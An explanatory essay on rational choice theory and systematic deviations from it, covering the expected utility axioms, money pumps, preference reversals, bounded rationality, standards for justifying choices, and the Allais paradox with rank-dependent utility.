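# Predictable irrationality in human choice: what rational-choice models can explain and what they can justify

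## What rational choice requires and what counts as a systematic deviation

Rational choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, describes how a person with consistent aims would choose among options. Its best-known version is expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. An option's value is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. It is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (how to choose means to the ends one already has), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Economists also use it to predict what people will do.

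Rational-choice theory often fails to predict what people choose, and many of the failures repeat. People give up a chance of more money to be certain of a prize, then take the same extra risk when neither option is certain. Adding an inferior product to the shelf changes which of two better products they buy. Researchers call a departure from the theory a systematic deviation when it runs in the same direction across people or occasions, so that an observer can predict it.

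### Preferences and the axioms

In rational choice theory, a person weakly prefers one option to another when she finds it at least as good. Completeness requires that she can compare any two options in this way, even if she finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.

Both conditions have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions completeness with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone might not rank these at all, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses avoid the problem, since she has to choose something.

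The doubt about transitivity comes from cases in which people compare each pair of options by a different feature. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, and B is no slower. She compares B and C by safety, and C is no less safe. She compares C and A by beauty, and A is more beautiful. Her preferences are then circular. The standard objection to such preferences is that they expose a person to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her worse off for sure. The buyer owns A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays $100 to exchange C for A, so she ends up with the car she began with and $100 less.

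A utility function represents a person's preferences if it gives one option at least as high a number as another exactly when she finds the first at least as good as the second. For any finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences. "She maximises utility" means only that her preferences fit on a single list from worst to best, and she need not have any numbers in mind.

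A ranking of outcomes isn't enough for choices that involve risk, because whether a chance is worth taking depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure these differences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative distances stay the same.

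This method takes for granted that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when that is true. Besides completeness and transitivity they needed two further axioms:

- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in a person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. People often balk at this when A is death and C is a small sum of money, yet the same people cross a road to pick up a $10 note.
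- **The independence axiom.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers "Bangkok on heads, stay home on tails" to "Amsterdam on heads, stay home on tails".

The case for independence is that both coin lotteries give her the same thing on tails and one gives her something she likes better on heads, so she can ignore the part they share. The case against it is that outcomes may not be separable in this way, because how bad it feels to win nothing may depend on what else she could have had.

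A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms require only consistency, so they place almost no limit on what she may want.

Dominance is a simpler requirement, and most rivals of expected utility theory keep it. The version for lotteries, first-order stochastic dominance, requires a person to prefer one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amount. A 90% chance of $25 dominates a 10% chance of $25. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less will respect this. Violations are rare when the comparison is this plain. On the research-methods blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn writes that about 3% of participants in earlier experiments made such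 incoherent valuations. Researchers can therefore use dominance violations as a rough gauge of how many participants are confused or inattentive.

### Expected utility and the price of risk

For a lottery L that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the formula is:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Suppose a woman whose utility for money is its square root, u(x) = √x, has a 90% chance of winning $25 and otherwise gets nothing. The utility of $25 is 5 and the utility of $0 is 0, so the expected utility of the lottery is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the lottery, is therefore 4.5² = $20.25. The lottery's average payoff is 0.9 × $25 = $22.50, so she would give up as much as $2.25 on average to avoid the risk. Economists call this risk aversion.

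The gap arises because the square root function is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first $6.25 raises her utility from 0 to 2.5, and she needs another $18.75 to gain the next 2.5. Losing the prize would therefore lower her utility more than an equal extra gain would raise it. Every concave function has this effect, whether the chance of winning is small or large. With the square root function, a 10% chance of $25 is worth only $0.25 to her, although its average payoff is $2.50.

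Risk aversion alone does not violate expected utility theory. But a person whose utility function is concave throughout cannot value a 10% chance of $25 above $2.50 while valuing a 90% chance of $25 below $22.50. People in experiments often do this. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the pattern into prospect theory, their 1979 alternative to expected utility, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

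(For rewards that come at different times, the standard model has a further rule, exponential discounting, under which each day of delay shrinks value by the same proportion.)

### How random error can look like a bias

People are also inconsistent in no particular direction. They often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries twice within a few minutes. Someone whose settled value for a lottery is $20.25 might value it at $18 on one occasion and $22.50 on another. Treating these differences as harmless assumes that they cancel over many answers, which happens only if error is as likely to push an answer up as down. Many experiments do not meet that condition.

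In Simonsohn's example, people in an experiment state their value for a lottery on a scale from $0 to $25. Someone who has stopped paying attention picks a point anywhere on the scale, and such answers average about $12.50. For a 10% chance of $25, whose average payoff is $2.50, almost the whole scale lies above the correct answer. For a 90% chance, whose average payoff is $22.50, almost the whole scale lies below it. Suppose four people in five answer with the exact average payoff and one in five answers at random. The mean valuation of the 10% chance is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, and the mean valuation of the 90% chance is $20.50. The group appears to overvalue the 10% chance and undervalue the 90% chance by $2 each, as prospect theory predicts, though no one in it has such a preference.

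Careless answers created some of the long-shot pattern on the scale, but they hide some of it when people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. Careless answers to this question split evenly, so if 70% of the attentive participants want the long shot and one answer in five is careless, the observed share falls to 66%. A pattern that survives in a format where error works against it cannot be entirely due to carelessness. How much of the long-shot pattern survives is in dispute. Simonsohn's post criticizes experiments by the economist Ryan Oprea. Oprea (2025) responds in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, reporting that valuation errors lean the same way even among participants who got every training question right.

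The same problem can distort comparisons between groups of people. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues explain it with two imaginary people, Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk. Each works down a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the riskier one improving row by row. Ann never errs, but Beth sometimes picks the wrong option. Suppose the list has ten rows and Ann takes the safe lottery in the first two. If Beth errs one time in ten, she will make 2.6 safe choices on average, because she has eight chances to pick the safe lottery by mistake and only two to pick the risky one by mistake. She will therefore look more risk-averse than Ann. On another list, where Ann takes the safe lottery eight times, Beth averages 7.4 and looks less risk-averse.

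Andersson and his colleagues gave both kinds of list to a large sample of the Danish public. People with lower cognitive ability appeared more averse to risk on one list and less averse on the other. The relation between ability and risk aversion disappeared once the statistical model allowed the error rate to vary with ability. People with lower cognitive ability hold fewer stocks, and if the reason is error rather than taste, help with financial decisions might make them better off.

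Random error can even look like a violation of the independence axiom. Let A be a sure payment and B a chance of a larger one, and let C and D be the same two options with each probability of winning divided by four. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. Suppose she misjudges the total value of each option by a random amount, and so picks A over B only 80% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, but the error stays as large as before. If the error is normally distributed, she picks C over D only about 58% of the time. An experimenter who compares the two rates sees a shift from the safer option to the riskier one, which is usually taken as a sign that people violate independence. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and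 colleagues, 2024) concludes that choice rates of this kind reveal little about underlying preferences without strong assumptions about the error.

The result depends on where the error enters, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. If her liking for money varies from moment to moment but she applies the expected utility formula correctly each time, cutting the probabilities shrinks the error along with the gap, and she picks A and C equally often. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter criterion, which counts a person as preferring an option only if she picks it more than half the time. By that criterion, rates of 80% and 58% show the same preference, and only a reversed majority counts against expected utility. They prove that error alone cannot produce a violation under this test in any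 of the standard models of random choice they examine, though some of the proofs need extra assumptions.

### Limits on thinking

The axioms also assume a great deal of calculation. The economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing "economic man", who knows every option and computes the best one, with a chooser who has only the knowledge and computing power that people actually have. Simon later called this bounded rationality. His chooser sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and stops. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, which makes sense when offers arrive one at a time and a refused buyer does not come back. Simon also tried the method on chess. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations, but by searching only for clearly winning positions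 he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. His 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described two ways to "satisfice", or settle for "good enough". A chooser can find the best option in a simplified picture of the world or an acceptable option in a more realistic one.

Resource rationality applies the idea of a best choice to ways of deciding: a way of deciding is resource-rational if it is the best one given limits on time, attention and computation. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in the 1960s with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory treats the digit as already known to the person betting, since it follows from what she knows, so she would have to compute it to comply with the theory. Suppose the prize is $10 and computing the digit would take $12 worth of her time. A blind guess is right one time in ten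 and earns $1 on average, while computing the digit loses $2, so she does better to guess. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. The psychologist Nick Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, describes rational computation under limited resources as a focus of current research. One proposal is that the mind estimates probabilities from a few mental samples instead of calculating them, which would explain some familiar errors in judging chances.

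### Four responses to a deviation

When people systematically depart from the model, theorists can weaken an axiom, expand the account of what people care about, add limits on thinking, or call the choice an error. All four responses fit the choices of the car buyer whose preferences run in a circle, so her case shows how they differ.

Weakening transitivity means accepting that preferences can be circular. The philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, argues that there is no reason to expect transitivity when different features matter in different comparisons. For each axiom, some theories do without it. Dropping completeness allows for indecision, and dropping continuity allows a person to prefer one thing infinitely more than another. Prospect theory and several related theories drop independence.

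Adding to what people are assumed to care about means redescribing the options. John Broome, a philosopher who holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means, argues that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the car's description should include that fact. "A, when C is the alternative" and "A, when B is the alternative" then become different options, and the preferences no longer form a circle. Without limits on redescription, this response can make any choice count as consistent, because some difference in circumstances can always be found.

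If we account for limits on thinking, we also have to count the effort a buyer saves. Comparing cars on one striking feature at a time is far quicker than weighing every feature of every car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Tversky, who studied intransitive choices in 1969, allowed that a method that sometimes produces circular preferences might be better once its lower effort is considered.

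The remaining response is that she made a mistake. Psychologists who take this view often divide the mind into a fast, intuitive, error-prone system and a slow, careful one, and attribute the mistake to the fast one. Chater finds this division unsatisfying because rational models work best for vision and the control of movement, which are fast and involve no deliberation. Calling the choice an error requires a standard that the buyer herself has reason to accept, whichever system is at fault. In her case, the standard usually proposed is avoiding the $100 loss in the money pump.

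## When a model explains a choice and when it justifies it

A theorist can easily fit a model to the car buyer's circular choices by treating car A as a different option depending on what else was on offer. The theorist ranks "A when B was on offer" first, B second, C third and "A when C was on offer" last. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 then reproduce all three of the buyer's choices, and the same method works for any cycle.

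In the new ranking, she prefers "A when B was on offer" to "A when C was on offer". Nobody can test this, because nobody can offer her a choice between those two options. Tversky warned in 1975 that if theorists may redescribe outcomes without limit, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote this remark in their survey of such defences, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*

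### Fitting, explaining and relabelling

To explain a choice, a model has to rule something out. *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (Dekel and Lipman, 2010) gives the example of a man who buys insurance. Saying that he just likes insurance policies fits the purchase but tells us nothing else about him. If we say he dislikes risk, we can also predict how he will invest his savings, and that prediction could be false.

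Some redescriptions pass this test. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes the middle-sized piece of cake when offered three, but the smallest when the largest is removed. This looks inconsistent because the piece she chose before is still available. Relabelling that piece as "the middle piece when a larger one was there" removes the inconsistency but predicts nothing about a plate of four. If we suppose instead that she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest piece, both choices follow, and we can predict that she will take the second largest of four pieces.

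John Broome proposed a limit on relabelling. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is worse than just staying at home, so Broome allows the two labels, and Maurice's preferences no longer run in a circle.

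Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Under Broome's rule, Herb's outcomes get no extra labels, because the other shares on offer do not affect what Fiat shares will earn.

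Many cases fall between these two. In Filipović's version, Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying home because at home he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether this feeling justifies a new label, we must already know whether it is rational for him to act on it, which the rule was supposed to determine. The philosopher James Dreier raised a different difficulty. An outsider may find a good reason for a person's choices that was never her own reason, and the choices may still be inconsistent by her own standards. Baccelli and Mongin therefore think it better, where possible, to find out whether she cares about the difference, although they doubt that people can answer this in complicated cases.

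Broome's rule separates justifying a choice from fitting a model to it, but it relies on a judgment about which differences are worth caring about, and the consistency axioms cannot supply that judgment.

### Predicting "as if"

Economists have a well-known argument that a model need not describe how people think. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, compared people who make economic decisions to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and calculates with them very quickly, though nobody believes that he does. Similarly, Friedman and Leonard Savage had written in 1948 that people choose among risks "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On this view, evidence about how people think counts neither for nor against the theory.

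*Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) extends this reading to prospect theory and to models built from simple rules of thumb, arguing that people could not carry out the steps in those models either. Many economists and psychologists who use these models disagree, because they hope to describe how people actually decide.

The "as if" defence works for prediction, but it gives the chooser no reason to think she chose well. We might predict a poor billiards player's shots just as accurately by supposing that he aims two degrees to the left of the pocket, but that wouldn't mean he ought to miss. The formulas that predict an expert's shots seem to justify them only because we already know that the point of billiards is to sink the balls. With choices among lotteries or jobs, the standard of success is itself in dispute, so a defence of the choice has to supply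 one. Each candidate standard below is tested against the same pattern of choice, which psychologists found around 1970.

### Protection from loss

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. The P-bet offered a high probability of winning and the $-bet offered a larger prize, as in a 90% chance of $10 against a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average. Many people chose the P-bet and then put the higher price on the $-bet. The pattern appeared in all three experiments, which varied whether people named a buying or a selling price and whether they played the bets for real.

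The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from careless experiments, so in 1979 they repeated the study with tighter controls and real payments. When paid subjects chose the P-bet, they priced the $-bet higher about 70% of the time. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, was far rarer.

Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet, prices it at $8 and prices the $-bet at $12. If she will trade at those prices, a dealer can do the following:

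1. Sell her the $-bet for $12.
2. Let her swap it for the P-bet, which she prefers.
3. Buy the P-bet from her for $8.

She has no bet and is $4 poorer, and the dealer can start again. This cycle is called a money pump. It works only if she will buy at the price she named, but people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) ran such a money pump on real subjects. People who had shown the reversal lost money to the experimenters, and after a few rounds of trading most of them stopped reversing. This is some evidence that people themselves regard the loss as a reason to change. But in another recorded interview, an experimenter pressed a subject who preferred one bet yet priced it at 400 points and the other at 550. The subject refused to lower the 550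 price, saying it wouldn't be right because the bet was not worth less.

Philosophers have objected that a person with inconsistent preferences need not lose anything if she can see ahead. Before the dealer's first offer, she can work out that buying the $-bet will lead her to swap it and then to sell the P-bet for $8. She declines because she would rather keep her $12 than end up with $8.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a case in which the dealer visits exactly three times, whatever the woman does. She begins with a $10 note, which she ranks below the $-bet (worth $12 to her) and above the P-bet (worth $8 to her). On each visit the dealer offers, for a ten-cent fee, to exchange what she holds for something she prefers: the $-bet if she holds the note, the P-bet if she holds the $-bet, or a $10 note if she holds the P-bet. The fee is too small to change any of these preferences.

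On the last visit she will accept, since no more trades will follow. On the second visit she knows that she will trade once more whatever she does now. If she accepts, she will end up one step further round the circle, with something she likes better, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies on the first visit. She ends up with her $10 note and thirty cents poorer, although she saw every step coming, so foresight protects her from only some dealers.

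A money pump gives her a reason to change something but doesn't determine what. She could lower the $12, raise the $8, or decide that she prefers the $-bet. Any of these can remove the inconsistency, and each implies a different attitude to risk. The threat of loss also matters little if she never meets a dealer who would exploit the inconsistency. And consistency allows a wide range of preferences, since even someone who would sell both bets for a dime could pass every test of this kind.

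### The best choice within limits

Perhaps the woman is doing as well as anyone could with limited time and attention. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by suggesting that people set a price by starting with the amount to win and adjusting it downward. Someone who starts at $90 and adjusts too little will overprice the $-bet, while the P-bet starts at only $10, which leaves less room for error. People do not need this shortcut when they choose between the two bets.

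Later evidence also suggests that people think differently when they price options than when they choose between them. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, allowed for people sometimes answering the same question differently. They found that people were fairly regular within each task and that the reversals did not come mainly from circular choices.

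If careful pricing would save the woman $4 but take $5 worth of her time, the shortcut is resource-rational. But a theorist who has already seen her lose $4 can always suppose that the time was worth $5, and if she had lost $40 he could suppose it was worth $50. This is relabelling again, with a hidden cost in place of a hidden difference between outcomes. In *As-if behavioral economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer make a similar complaint about much of behavioural economics, where researchers add parameters to fit the choices without showing that people think the way the model describes.

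The remedy is to measure the cost of effort separately and hold it fixed. If pricing a bet carefully takes ten minutes and she earns $30 an hour, the cost is $5. She should therefore stop using the shortcut when the prizes are a hundred times larger, because it would then lose her $400. Grether and Plott's experiment allows a rough check of this kind. Reversals were no rarer among subjects who played for money than among those who did not, which counts against saved effort as the whole explanation. The check is weak because the stakes were small.

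Even when the effort of doing the arithmetic is measured well, it justifies only her use of the shortcut, not the $12 itself. If a friend does the arithmetic for her and shows her that her prices conflict with her choice, she has no effort left to save and needs another reason to keep both.

### Whether the chooser stands by it

That situation is close to a definition of rationality that the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave in 2001. Under this reflective test, behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it when someone shows her an analysis of it. Gilboa (2010) stresses in *Questions in Decision Theory* that the analysis must contain no new facts. A loss is a new fact, so a gambler who regrets a bet because it lost may still have been rational. Someone fails the test if she regrets her circular preferences when a theorist points out the circle.

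Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, adds that the analysis must be one she could have carried out herself at the time. He compares two failures to live up to standard theory:

- **Framing effects.** People choose differently when the same options come in different words, such as "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die". Gilboa has taught many classes in which students did this, and none of them tried to defend it.
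- **Chess.** In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Logic alone settles which, but no practicable method finds the answer. A player who learns this has no reason to feel embarrassed by her games, and she will play no better tomorrow.

By this test, therefore, framing effects are irrational for most people, while imperfect chess is rational. The test allows for limits on thinking without anyone having to quantify them.

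The definition has some strange consequences, which Gilboa acknowledges. The same behaviour can be rational for one person and irrational for another, so we cannot tell whether a person is rational from her choices alone and have to talk to her. Someone who violates the independence axiom counts as irrational if she understands a theorist's explanation of it and wants to change her answer, but as rational if she doesn't understand the explanation and keeps her answer.

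Gilboa accepts this because he wants the test to help us decide, when theory and behaviour conflict, whether to teach people the theory or change it. If people who understand the theory want to follow it, teaching will help them by their own standards. If they don't, they will go on choosing as before, and the theory has failed as advice. Whether people are more willing to follow transitivity than independence is then an empirical question, and the answer may vary with education or culture.

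A person's reaction to an argument is good but not conclusive evidence of which standards she accepts. She may give way to a bad argument from someone with authority, or reject a good one out of pride. The interviewer who urged the subject to lower a price of 550 points openly pushed hard. If the subject had given in, we couldn't have told whether the argument or the pressure was responsible. Researchers who let people revise choices that break an axiom have to design their experiments to account for this problem.

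### Convincing others and not being convinced

The reflective test combines two standards, and a choice may meet only one of them. A person may be unable to show that her choice is right, even though nobody else can show that it is wrong. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong.

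They suggest thinking of "can convince" as "has a proof". A proof may use accepted facts, statistics, logic and the axioms of decision theory. A preference is objectively rational if it can be proved in this way from objective facts. A person's preferences are subjectively rational if no contradiction follows from all of them taken together. They use "objective" to mean only that people can agree, and note that "intersubjective" would be more exact.

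Objective rationality often gives no answer. There is no proof that the P-bet is better or worse than the $-bet, but a person who has to choose will pick one, and either choice can be subjectively rational. The woman who also puts a higher price on the bet she rejected is in a weaker position, since anyone can show her that her preferences form a circle. Gilboa and colleagues expect such a person to be open to persuasion, so they require both objective and subjective rationality to be transitive.

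They treat the independence axiom differently when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow in a town the chooser has never heard of, and another pays $10 if it does not. She knows nothing about the town's weather and finds the tickets equally good. Now mix each of them, by the toss of a fair coin, with the rain ticket:

- The rain ticket mixed with itself is still the rain ticket, and her chance of winning is as unknown as before.
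- The dry ticket mixed with the rain ticket gives her a 50% chance of $10 whether or not it rains.

Independence requires her to find these two mixtures equally good. She prefers the second, because she knows its chances. Gilboa and his colleagues think she can reasonably hold to that, so they do not require independence of subjective rationality in such cases. They do require it of objective rationality, where someone who has proved that one option is at least as good as another can extend the proof to the mixtures. (Their formal model represents her ignorance by a set of possible probabilities in place of a single one.)

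Someone who can convince reasonable people that her choice is right has fully justified it. Someone who merely cannot be convinced otherwise has a weaker claim. No one can show that her choice is impermissible, but the opposite choice may be permissible too. Stubbornness can also look like subjective rationality, so it matters why arguments against her choice fail to convince her.

### Mistakes and improvable choices

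Economists who design taxes, warnings or default options need to know when a person could have chosen better, even if she has nothing to be embarrassed about. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims, pursued only those aims and calculated perfectly would have chosen differently.

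An improvable choice need not be a mistake. In Savage's bet, a person wins $10 for naming a remote digit of π, but computing it takes $12 worth of effort. Guessing is the best she can do, so it isn't a mistake. But unless her guess happens to be right, it is improvable, because someone who could calculate without effort would have named the correct digit. If a hundred people faced the same bet, a planner could also do better by spending the $12 worth of effort once and winning $10 for each of them. Bernheim and colleagues prefer the word "improvable" partly because researchers can rarely tell whether a shortcut was worth taking.

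They describe a decision as a search through a set of options, X. Each option leads to consequences with certain probabilities, which they write as F, and the person's aims, u, rank those prospects. She can go wrong in three ways:

- **Misunderstanding the options (characterization failure).** She overlooks some of the options in X, or has the wrong idea of what they lead to.
- **Misjudging her aims (judgment failure).** She ranks the prospects by some other objective, v, when u is what she really cares about.
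- **Failing to optimise (optimization failure).** She understands the options and her aims but does not find or pick the best one.

Any of these failures makes her way of deciding unreliable, although she may still pick the best option by luck. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right about pricing, the woman with the two bets fails to optimise. She knows the odds and the prizes but makes a mistake when she turns them into a price.

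Misunderstanding is the easiest of these to detect, because a researcher can ask people what they think the options are and check their answers. Failures to optimise leave fewer traces. A person who understands every option may consider only some of them. Or she may dislike risk but find it tiring to work out how much, and so go by average payoffs when the stakes are small. Her choices would look like those of a textbook optimiser even though they could be improved. Bernheim and his colleagues tested several ways of finding such cases, with mixed results. They also think that wrongly calling a choice improvable is worse than missing one that is, since a government might use the verdict to overrule people. A choice that passes a test may still have faults that the test doesn't look for.

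Bernheim and his colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgment. To support the claim that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health, a researcher might show that the drinkers care about their health but never think about it, underestimate the risks, or don't realise what diabetes is like to live with. These are all misunderstandings of the consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher has no further fact to show her.

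## The Allais paradox: preferring certainty against the independence axiom

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known objection to the independence axiom in 1952, the year he clashed with the American defenders of expected utility at a conference in Paris. His example consists of two choices. He gave the prizes in French francs, but later writers usually use dollars.

First choice:

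- **A:** $1 million for certain.
- **B:** a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Second choice:

- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and then D. They won't risk a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they go for the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both choices:

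1. Preferring A to B means u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0).
2. Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).
3. Preferring D to C means 0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0).
4. Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m).

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. An expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk enough takes A and C, and one who dislikes it less takes B and D. Choosing B and C would be as inconsistent as choosing A and D, but Mongin (2019) observes in *The Allais paradox* that most people who break the rule choose A and D, so the deviation is systematic.

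To see which axiom is at stake, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every option:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under the independence axiom, the shared tickets should not affect the decision, so a person should choose either A and C or B and D. Economists call the pattern of choosing A and D the common consequence effect, after the outcome that both options share on the other 89 tickets.

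The argument also assumes that a person treats a lottery drawn in two stages like a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin points out that the experiments cannot show whether this assumption or independence has failed. Most theorists blame independence, partly because that makes it easier to build alternative theories.

Psychologists and economists began careful experiments on the paradox in the late 1960s. In most of the early studies, between 27% and 42% of subjects violated expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory reported a rate of 61% with smaller prizes in Israeli currency. When subjects chose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 66% chance of 2,400, 82% took the certain amount. When they chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% took the chance at the larger prize.

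### The common ratio version

Allais also invented a second problem, in which both probabilities of winning shrink by the same factor. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 80% of subjects preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

If the utility of nothing is 0, the majority's first choice means u(3,000) > 0.80·u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.20·u(4,000), so the same people should have taken the 25% chance of 3,000. Multiplying by 0.25 uses the independence axiom, since it mixes each option with a 75% chance of nothing.

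### Weighting probabilities by rank

A theory that allows these choices has to let an equal change in probability matter more at some probabilities than at others. Going from A to B raises the chance of winning nothing from 0% to 1%, and going from C to D raises it from 89% to 90%. Prospect theory handles this with a weighting function, w, which turns each probability into a decision weight.

Weighting each outcome's probability separately can imply that a person values a lottery at less than its smallest payoff. Suppose w(0.5) is 0.46 and she values money at its face amount. She would then value a lottery that pays $100 or $101 with equal chances at 0.46 × 100 + 0.46 × 101, or about $92.

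The economist John Quiggin avoided this in 1982 with what is now called rank-dependent utility. His formula weights the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of a lottery is:

V = u(x₁) + w(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on up to Pₙ. The person counts the worst outcome in full, because she is sure of at least that much, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by its weight. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

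Suppose w(p) = p², and utility is the square root of the prize in millions, so that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2.236. The four options then come out as follows:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 = 0.9925
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2.236 = 0.0224

She chooses A and D. The chance of $5 million instead of $1 million adds 0.0124 in both choices. But reducing the probability of winning from 100% to 99% subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, while reducing it from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D.

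The same function cannot produce the common ratio pattern. Squaring preserves ratios, so 0.20² is the same fraction of 0.25² as 0.80² is of 1. Prospect theory's usual curve does produce it:

w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ)

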